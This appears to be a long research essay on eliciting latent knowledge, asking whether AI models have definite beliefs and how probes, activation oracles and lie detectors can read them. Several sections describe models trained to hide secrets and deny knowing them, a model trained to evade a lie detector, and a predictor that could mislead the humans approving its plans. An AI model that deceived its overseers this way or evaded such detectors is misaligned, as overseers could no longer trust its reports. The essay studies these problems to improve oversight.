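The vault predictor has a narrower task than a chatbot, so it is easier to guess what it is "trying" to do. But it only makes forecasts, so it has no other behaviour that could reveal that a forecast was insincere.

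### What the predictor's forecasts can settle

Suppose a plan ends with a robber leaving a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond. Here are three attributions and what each leads us to expect, assuming that the predictor aims to forecast the video accurately:

| Plan given to the predictor | It believes the diamond is gone | It believes the diamond is still there | It believes only that the camera will show a diamond |
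|---|---|---|---|
| The screen stays up | Video of a diamond | Video of a diamond | Video of a diamond |
| A gripper then brings whatever is on the stand to the lens | Empty gripper | Diamond in the gripper | No prediction without a further belief |
| A recording replaces the live feed before the gripper moves | The recording | The recording | No prediction without a further belief |

The original forecast fits all three descriptions. Adding the gripper separates the first two. The third can explain an empty gripper if we add the belief that the camera will show one, but it needs another belief for every new variation of the plan. A thousand variations would require a thousand beliefs about camera images, whereas one belief about the diamond and some general knowledge of rooms and robots could explain the same behaviour. Dennett's test therefore favours "it believes the diamond is gone",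 because the third description hardly compresses the behaviour.

A predictor that aimed to get plans approved might still forecast a diamond while believing that the camera would show an empty stand. Training would penalise this whenever people carried out the plan and compared the forecast with the real video. But people never carry out most of the plans that the search considers, so they could not check those forecasts directly.

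The last row of the table is a harder case. Once a recording has replaced the feed, nothing that happens to the diamond can affect the video. If we changed the plan so that the replacement failed, the predictor might forecast an empty stand. That would show that it can work out what happened to the diamond when the video depends on it, but not that it did so for the original plan.

Two predictors could give the same forecast for every possible plan but compute it differently. The first always works through the whole robbery before checking whether the feed is a recording. The second checks the feed first and, if it finds a recording, skips the rest. Someone who identifies beliefs with patterns in outputs must say that the two predictors believe the same things, even though only the first has worked out, for this plan, that the diamond is gone.

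### The realist reply

A realist says that the two predictors differ in what they know, and that researchers can find the difference by looking inside them. Fodor held an especially strong form of realism, on which beliefs are sentence-like formulas in the brain. The realist's reply requires only the weaker claim that how a system produces its behaviour can matter to what it knows. Even some philosophers who draw heavily on interpretationism accept this claim.

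*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Finding the concepts that are active in a model isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model that represents "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the model treats a proposition as a belief or a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. A complete log for the vault predictor would include whatever it believed about the diamond.

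Chalmers models this project on interpretationism. Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour to work from, but in 1974 David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers's interpreter starts from the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its environment, so it can examine the system's mechanism as well as its behaviour. He keeps the principle that a system tends to do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, which he thinks is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

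For Chalmers, the evidence about a state's content includes what information the state carries and how the system uses that information. For instance, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and decoded the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece decoded as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The decoding shows that the activations carried information about the piece, and the changed moves show that the network used it. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of how such facts determine a system's attitudes, and that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. He therefore offers a research programme but not yet a principled definition.

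He also answers the claim that a next-word predictor has no use for truth. To predict words as well as possible, a model may need generally true beliefs about the world, because the world influences what people write. The same applies to predicting videos. So it is reasonable to look for states that track the truth, but the best way to predict could sometimes be a shortcut that tracks only the words or the images.

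Examining inner structure can also fail to support the realist. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can exploit this habit, so the pattern is real in Dennett's sense. But the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a separate search of possible moves. If the predictor's "belief" about the diamond were like this, a probe might find nothing corresponding to it. The predictor would then lack the kind of internal feature that the 2021 criteria require, so the breaker could not use it as a clear case.

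### What a general agent must have learned

A mathematical proof shows that in one setting a capable system must have learned facts about its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to a given next state stays the same over time. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and makes no random choices.

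People can give the agent goals such as "reach this state", as well as sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals and choices between sequences. The agent must be good at all of them. Its chance of achieving any such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate. For any $n$ above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

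$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition has probability 0.3 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the agent can handle 101 sub-goals and at most about 0.007 when it can handle 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a jammed door opens on 30% of pushes. We ask the agent to bring about one of two outcomes: the door opens at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than $k$ times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. An agent that makes the best choice will pick "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and "at most $k$" when $k$ is high, switching at about 30. We can therefore estimate the door's probability from the switching point, without looking inside the agent.

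Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices by such agents need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

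This result is stronger than finding it convenient to describe an agent as having beliefs. As Richens and colleagues note, we can invent beliefs and desires that fit even an agent acting at random that has learned nothing. Their theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities, to within a known error. Because it uses only the agent's choices, it fits Dennett's mild realism at least as well as Fodor's stronger kind. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains an accurate model, but not that any part inside the agent stores one in a readable form.

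### Why a world model is not yet a belief

*World model* is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. In the theorem it means a set of transition probabilities. These might include the chance that a robber who enters the vault gets away with the diamond, but not whether a robber has entered. A belief that the diamond is gone is about the actual state of the vault. The theorem does not address such beliefs, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so there is nothing hidden to elicit.

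The model also uses terms that people supplied. We can estimate the probability the agent assigns to the door opening because we can describe that event and give the agent goals about it. To do the same with the diamond, we would need an agent that reliably achieves goals about the real diamond, even when the cameras mislead us. Training such an agent, or checking that we had one, would run into the original problem.

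Even a representation of the right state in the right terms might not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a state can carry information without being a belief, and that even minds with beliefs have other representational states. Beliefs differ from those other states in the standard of correctness that applies to them. A supposition, for example, is not mistaken just because it is false. The predictor might represent a theft as one possibility among several, or represent what a person watching the video would think, without treating either as true. Richens and colleagues themselves decline to draw conclusions about what their agents know.

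*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see everything, and to agents that make random choices, if their failure rate is below one half. The theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states. The agent therefore needs the real probabilities to choose the likelier goal, even though it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals concern only observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

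The vault is closer to this last case, since the predictor learns to forecast a video and the search selects plans by how the video looks. But if the camera sometimes shows an empty stand, keeping track of the diamond helps the predictor forecast the video, whereas it would not help an agent whose observations never change. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world we can recover from an optimal agent whose goals concern only what it observes.

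## What experiments on language models show about a single readable belief

The case that there is no fact about what a model knows has so far been mostly philosophical, but it has consequences that researchers can test. Suppose a language model definitely believes that Nairobi is in the southern hemisphere. Different ways of reading this belief from the model's activations should then give the same answer, even when someone rewords the question or adds irrelevant text. If the sceptic is right and the model has only a loose collection of tendencies, the answer should depend on the method, the context and the wording.

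Neither agreement nor disagreement between two methods would be decisive by itself. They can agree because both track the same wrong thing, such as what most people believe, and they can disagree because one of them is bad. So when their readings differ, it matters whether a better method makes them agree.

### Looking for truth without labels

Training a probe normally requires labelled examples, and people can label only what they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use logic in place of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each text. It subtracts the average activation of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts,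 so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence. Without it, the probe could get zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. With both terms, that output has a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$. Neither term depends on whether the answers are right.

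CCS still got 71.2% of answers right, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and probes trained with labels got 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. ELK needs a reading like this, which stays accurate when the model's output gets worse. But the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends heavily on UnifiedQA.

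### What happens when someone adds "not"

Before proposing their four standards for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained the first kind on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. These probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was only 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60%.

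CCS did no better. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was 50 to 57%, usually because it had learned to detect the negation. On the last layer, it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated statements 0.04, although about half of each kind were true.

A model that believes the earth orbits the sun should reject the negation, so either LLaMA had no settled belief or the probes were measuring something else. Levinstein and Herrmann favoured the second explanation, but left whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. *Truth is Universal* proposed a new classifier to address the failure on negations, and reports that it is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. We would expect this result if the earlier probes had been at fault.

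Levinstein and Herrmann also objected to CCS on more general grounds. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the consistency test as well as "true" does, so tests of coherence can exclude some properties but can't single out truth.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it has found a model's beliefs, either. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, and you make good forecasts by reversing them. Your forecasts depend entirely on his tips, but they aren't what he believes, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe could get accurate answers from a model's activations even if those answers aren't the model's beliefs and play no part in producing its output.

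### Alice's opinion and the model's own

The objection to CCS is stronger than this example suggests, because *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe for any yes-or-no property of questions can achieve the best possible CCS loss. If $h$ is 1 for questions that have the property (an even number of letters, for example) and 0 for those that don't, the probe can output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. These two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

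The proof does not show that a simple probe can compute every such property, or that training would find it. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it predicted the random word perfectly. When they instead added that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, CCS predicted Alice's opinion.

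In a subtler version, the model had to name the topic of a text. Its prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

This looks like the sceptic's prediction come true, since the same method read the same model in two incompatible ways. But probes trained with labels still worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers had not disappeared from the activations. The model apparently represented both the facts and something related to Alice's opinion, and CCS had no way to tell which was the model's own view. (Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film reviews, CCS may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.)

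They expect the same trouble for other methods that search for a consistent set of answers. Predicting text from the internet is easier for a model that represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be fairly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which attempts to repair CCS, identifies the underlying assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent feature left once we remove the difference between "yes" and "no" texts.

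Labels solve only part of the problem because they record what people know about the world. The goal is to read what the model knows, and Farquhar and colleagues say there is currently no well-defined procedure for labelling that.

### Models that learn to be wrong about some things

One way round this difficulty is to train a model to make errors of a known kind. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob's answers treat a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, as in 120 + 45 = 265.

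They trained probes on Alice's prompts, tested them on Bob's, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is chance). The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, which is closer to the situation in ELK. The results varied by subject, from 92% for a question about hemispheres to 40% for science questions.

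On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. When applied to Bob's prompts, most probes in the middle layers still detected the right answer, but some in later layers detected Bob's wrong answers instead. The network may first work out the right answer and then convert it into Bob's. If so, the probes correctly detect what each layer contains.

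Varying the wording of prompts provides a sharper test. When Mallen and colleagues replaced their single template with a mixture of ten or more styles, the share of the gap that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to about zero. The best labelled probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%, and the model's own answers did not get much worse. If varied wording had broken up the model's knowledge, the labelled probe should have failed too, so the divergence came from CCS.

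Smith and colleagues would probably hesitate to call these models deceptive. They discuss a similar model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice, and think it is more likely to have a trained reflex than to be trying to make Alice believe something. The distinction matters less for ELK, where the question is whether the right answer is available in the network, not why the output differs from it.

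### Truth probes on new kinds of input

More recent work has found that the same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how researchers train the probe. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a predictor that uses only the words of each statement. When trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another and tested on Spanish translations of English words, the word-based predictor was right 49% of the time, while the probes for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model were both right 97% of the time. It is hard to explain this result unless the probes detect something close to truth.

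But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" statements, the probes were right 7% of the time for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The word-based predictor was always wrong. A likely explanation is that a probe can do well on statements like "sixty is larger than fifty" by tracking whether the first number is bigger, which gives the wrong answer every time for "smaller than". If so, the 7% came from a probe that reliably tracked the wrong quantity. The larger model's 55% is harder to interpret, because a probe that tracks a mixture of things would also score near chance.

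*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Here too, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU questions. We would expect the opposite if the model marked truth in a different way for each subject.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies one way a probe can fail. A probe trained only on cases in which the model complies with its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. It may then give wrong readings in other cases, even though a different linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations. A model may also learn to evade a particular method of reading its knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's own method, so one failed reading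 doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge.

Most truth probes sort statements only into true and false, so they place a made-up claim somewhere on that scale even if the model has no view about it. This can make it seem that the model has a belief when it doesn't, and such probes can't identify the cases in which a sceptic would be right. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests six probing methods on three classes: true, false and neither.

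*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked models the same yes-or-no questions three times, with randomness set to zero. All three answers matched in 331 of 396 combinations of model, language and question. The rate ranged from 98.0% for a GPT model in English to 71.7% for another model in Chinese. Of the 331 stable answers, 328 stayed the same when the instruction offered "no" before "yes". These experiments test only outputs, and a stable answer could still be insincere, but the results fit a model with many settled answers and some unsettled ones better than a model whose answers are all settled or all unsettled.

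Familiarity may help determine which of a model's answers are settled. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) changes which fictional or invented claims count as true and measures how much the models' other judgements of truth shift. These judgements tend to be more stable on familiar material.

### Models that keep a secret

Quirky models give wrong answers to questions whose answers they mostly learned before fine-tuning. Researchers can also plant the knowledge itself, so that they know exactly what a correct reading should find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny having it:

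- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never say it. The word does not appear in their training data, so they have to infer it from the hints.
- The User Gender models answer questions as though the user is a woman, or in other versions a man. They too have to infer this from examples.
- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that arrives in an encoded form called Base64.

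To check that the models had learned their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave them new tasks that required knowing those secrets. The User Gender models, for example, had to choose between two answers, where the correct one depended on the user's gender. All three families did much better than the original models, and about as well as original models whose prompts contained the secret.

A second, smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. It did best when the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model being audited finish it, which did not require looking inside that model. Methods of this kind raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for User Gender and the encoded instructions. They worked less well for Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the English word, but asking for the word in another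 language helped.

Tools that read activations also helped the auditor, though less. One of them, the logit lens, converts the activations in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. On ordinary prompts, it improved the auditor's guesses in most settings but gave almost no help when applied to the original model, so the signal came from the planted secret. The signal wasn't always clear, since another tool sometimes produced words for both genders at once.

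Readings of the model's activations got worse when someone asked it directly for the secret. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without consulting its secret, so the information appears in the activations only some of the time. Elga and Rayo's access tables describe this situation well. The Taboo model has the word available when it writes hints but may not when it refuses to talk. A probe that finds nothing during the refusal could be reading those activations correctly, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model does not know the word.

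Planting a secret can also make the test too easy. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for two of the families contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations were then constantly biased towards the secret, and reading the Taboo secret from inside the models was unrealistically successful.

### Asking another model to explain the activations

The tools above produce a score or a list of words, which someone still has to interpret. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Such a model, called an activation oracle, is close to the reporter that ELK describes. Its prompt contains placeholders, and the researchers add the target model's activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions. Its training included about a million examples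 of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations it received.

The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so they had not learned to detect planted secrets. They still beat the earlier methods that read a model's internals on all three families of secret-keeping models. On Taboo, they named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods. On the encoded instructions, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. Naming a word from scratch 21% of the time is a good result, but it is far too low to rely on a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles are often wrong and give no sign of when an answer is uncertain.

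A more serious worry is that an oracle could work out the text that the target model was reading and answer from that text. The oracle would then be supplying the answer itself, as a strong probe can. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues guard against it by asking about facts that the text does not contain. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, such as a Maria Silva who likes pizza. They then collected activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the openly available models got about 14% of these right, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

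The fine-tuned models' own behaviour may partly explain the oracles' low scores. The models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. For example, a model that could name Maria Silva's favourite food could not reliably say whether it was pizza.

This is the best evidence for the sceptic in these experiments, because it was unclear whether the model knew the fact even though the researchers had chosen and planted it themselves. Better probes might explain how the model manages one kind of question and not the other, but they would not change that behaviour. Anyone who wants a plain yes or no here has the same problem as Jack and his neighbour in apartment 23-H. In Mallen and colleagues' test of wording, by contrast, the model went on answering about as well as before while one probe's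 performance collapsed. Comparing a reading with the model's behaviour in this way can often show whether the tool is bad or the belief is patchy.

### Checking that a planted belief is there

A model may pass a test of its secret without having much of a belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs. They gave models trained to hide the user's gender new tasks in which gender mattered but wasn't mentioned. Cywiński and colleagues' model, whose secret was that the user is female, still treated the user as male 23% of the time.

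Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, starting from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. When a user asks one of the models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does and that it should deny knowing. On unfamiliar tasks, models based on the older Qwen version showed the intended behaviour 60% of the time, and those based on the newer one 78%. A model with a firm belief could still score below 100%, because the tasks made gender relevant without strictly requiring it.

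They then tried to detect the lies. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model gives its answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance, as it is for AUROC. The table compares models that lied because a prompt led them to with models trained to lie:

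| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still usually ranked a lie above an honest answer. Much of its failure came from a threshold that did not suit the new models. Balanced accuracy depends on that threshold, so on its own it could wrongly suggest that the probe had lost the signal completely.

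Cooney and colleagues fairly conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The results are weaker evidence about whether there is anything definite to detect. A lie detector looks for a sign that the model is lying, and a model could represent the user as female without also representing its denial as a lie. The Did-You-Lie probe also scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, made the models keep the gender secret, so the type of secret probably doesn't explain its failure on the trained models. On prompted lies across 31 models, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which agrees with Christiano's expectation that clear cases become more common as models improve.

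The fourth detector was another language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is circular, since they can't prove that a model believes something it denies unless they can already detect the belief. Their tests can therefore contain only lies that they can already detect in some way.

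### What a planted secret can't test

The successes count against the sceptical view that there is never a fact about what a model knows. For the User Gender models, three quite different kinds of evidence pointed to the planted answer: the models' choices on new tasks, the sentences they completed, and readings of their activations. Even if "the model knows the user is female" is only a convenient summary of this agreement, a reporter can still get the summary right.

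Knowledge that nobody planted may not be as definite. Researchers who plant a secret choose something clear-cut, such as a word or one of two genders, and remove cases that turn out badly. Cooney and colleagues discarded examples without a clear sign of the belief, and dropped one model because it did not lie consistently enough. These are sensible ways to build a test, but they filter out the kind of patchy knowledge that the biographies revealed by accident. Cywiński and colleagues point out that each of their secrets comes from a single round of fine-tuning, and that a secret that arises more naturally might be spread more widely through the network.

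Planted secrets are also in human terms, because the tester writes a fact in English and trains the model until its behaviour fits. These experiments can't show what happens under a severe ontology mismatch, because a tester can't plant a fact that no human concept describes. With the vault predictor, nobody would have chosen the fact in advance or know the right answer about the diamond. Researchers would have to judge a reading by whether it agreed with other readings and with the predictor's forecasts, and Alice's opinion also passed some of those tests.

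## Whether the worst-case problem becomes ill-posed

Experiments have found that language models clearly know some facts and know others only patchily. A strategy for the worst-case problem has to work for every predictor, so it can't leave out the patchy cases. If the sceptics are even partly right, some possible predictors have no definite knowledge to report. Whether this makes the problem ill-posed depends on how many such predictors there are and what they have in common.

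### Three grades of ill-posedness

An instance of ELK consists of a predictor, an input and a question. The mildest possibility is that a few instances have no right answer but most do. The request "Find a route that avoids steep hills" is similar. Some hills are borderline, but a route along the coast may obviously comply.

It would be worse if success at ELK were undefined for every predictor of a certain kind. A rule that ranks athletes by batting average has this defect, because it gives swimmers no rank.

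Finally, every instance could be undefined, even the one in which the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after the robber's screen rips. The sceptical argument must establish this to show that the goal of ELK is never well defined.

The argument that knowledge comes in degrees supports only the claim that, in some cases, whether a predictor knows about the diamond has no right answer. In the series of predictors that track the diamond better and better, this may be true of those in the middle, but not of those at the two ends.

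The question of what the predictor knows is incomplete until someone names a reader, but this doesn't imply total failure, because many instances have the same answer for every reader that anyone would seriously propose. The exceptions might form a class, such as predictors that store their conclusions in a form that large probes can read and small ones can't.

The argument from rival interpretations would also apply to every predictor if any mapping from activations to claims were allowed. With reasonable limits on mappings, it supports only the narrower conclusion that "what the model knows" is undefined for predictors whose ontology differs severely from ours.

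Only Churchland's view that there are no beliefs at all would leave every instance undefined, and even then much of the problem could be restated without mentioning beliefs. The 2021 criteria are mostly about features that correlate with the diamond's presence and lower the model's loss. Someone who denies that anything has beliefs can still agree that the predictor has such a feature and that a reporter's answer conflicts with it.

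### The reply from clear cases

The Alignment Research Center describes the goal of ELK as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Christiano and colleagues build this into their formal statement of the problem, which requires that the trained model never give an answer it *unambiguously* knows is worse than another. The breaker can therefore defeat a strategy only with an instance in which it is clear what the predictor knows.

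So far, breakers have managed this without a theory of knowledge. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ELK strategies and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them into families and describes a counterexample to each family.

One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. Suppose a robber hides each theft behind a screen showing the diamond, and takes 1 second to put it up the first time, half a second the second time, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a person watching would notice nothing. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but says the diamond is safe after the tenth, although the tenth is almost identical to the ninth. The direct translator gives much the same answer both times.

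The breaker replies with a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents, so an honest reporter must be very discontinuous and the penalty can favour the human simulator. If the predictor makes its forecast using a sentence that means "the diamond is not in the room", then under any reasonable definition of knowledge, a reporter that says the diamond is there is misreporting what the predictor knows.

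The Alignment Research Center admits it made many "fuzzy judgment calls" in awarding the prizes. But the difficult decisions it describes were about whether a counterexample was really new or relied on an extra pessimistic assumption, not about what a predictor knew.

### Verdicts that hold on every definition

We can make this reply exact with the idea of a sharpening, an admissible way of making a vague word precise. A sharpening of "tall" may draw the line at 180 or 183 centimetres, but not at 120. Someone 2 metres in height is tall on every sharpening, so we can call them tall without choosing one. A sharpening of "knows" is a definition that settles every instance and is right in the clear cases. A strategy definitely fails if it fails under every such definition, and definitely succeeds if it succeeds under every one.

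Here is an invented example with 100 instances. In each, a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows one, and the reporter answers either "safe" or "gone". It fails if it answers "safe" when the predictor knew that the diamond was gone. Suppose that there are four admissible definitions of knowing this:

- Use: the network relies on a feature that tracks the diamond.
- Readability: a probe of modest size can read the fact from the activations.
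- Coherence: the predictor's internal states about the diamond fit together.
- Forecasts: the forecasts vary with the plan as that belief would lead us to expect.

The definitions agree on the first 70 instances and disagree on the rest:

| Instances | Use | Readability | Coherence | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Knew | Knew | Knew | Knew |
| 41–70 | Didn't know | Didn't know | Didn't know | Didn't know |
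| 71–80 | Knew | Knew | Didn't know | Didn't know |
| 81–90 | Didn't know | Didn't know | Knew | Didn't know |
| 91–100 | Didn't know | Didn't know | Didn't know | Knew |

Four training strategies produce reporters that answer "gone" in different instances. The table counts each reporter's failures under each definition:

| Strategy | Answers "gone" in | Use | Readability | Coherence | Forecasts | Verdict |
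|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Definitely fails |
| B | 1–40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Definitely fails |
| C | 1–40, 71–80 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | No verdict |
| D | 1–40, 71–100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Definitely succeeds |

(A real test would also need instances in which the diamond is safe, since a reporter that always answered "gone" would pass this one.)

Strategy A produces the human simulator, and we can reject it without deciding which definition is right. Strategy B is stranger. It fails under all four definitions, but there is no instance in which they all agree that it fails. Let $F_d$ be the set of instances in which a strategy fails under definition $d$. The strategy definitely fails if $F_d$ is non-empty for every $d$. A clear counterexample requires more, namely a single instance that belongs to every one of these sets:

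$$\bigcap_d F_d\neq\emptyset.$$

Strategy A has 40 clear counterexamples and B has none. The word "heap" works in the same way. Every precise definition of it implies a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, but no single number is the smallest under every definition.

Christiano and colleagues' goal concerns single answers. B therefore meets it, although under every admissible definition its reporter sometimes withholds something the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues would probably accept this for now. They say that research will have made significant progress once it is debatable whether the model really knew.

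People may also disagree about which definitions are admissible, but this hardly affects the verdict on A. To change it, someone would need an admissible definition on which the predictor knew in none of the first 40 instances. Stipulating that a model knows only what its outputs show isn't admissible, because it is wrong in clear cases. The other verdicts are easier to change. B would no longer definitely fail if we admitted a definition that counted only instances 1 to 40 as knowledge, and D would no longer definitely succeed if we admitted one that also counted instance 41.

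### Why clear cases cannot certify a strategy

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required new contest submissions to handle any counterexample already posted in the comments, as well as all earlier ones. Any one of these clear cases could rule out a proposal, but a proposal that handled them all had only been shown to have no known counterexample yet.

Every worst-case claim has this problem, and mathematicians solve it with proofs. They can prove that a method for sorting numbers works on every list, including lists nobody has tried, because "sorted" has a definite meaning for every list. A proof that a strategy always gets honest reports would need "knows" to have a similarly definite meaning in every case. Christiano and colleagues hope for less than a proof, namely a strategy that "appears to work on paper" and is ready for testing.

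Vagueness alone doesn't make a proof impossible. Strategy D succeeds because it reports whatever *any* of the four definitions counts as knowledge. If researchers could find one definition broad enough to include everything the admissible definitions count as knowledge, they could try to prove that a strategy satisfies it without having to decide which of the others was right.

But a generous definition can easily require too much of the reporter. If the predictor counted as knowing everything an ideal reader could extract from it, the reporter would have to break codes, which would take far more computation than ELK allows. Nobody has found a definition that is generous enough to settle the disputes and that a reporter could still satisfy.

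### A world in which the translation is plain

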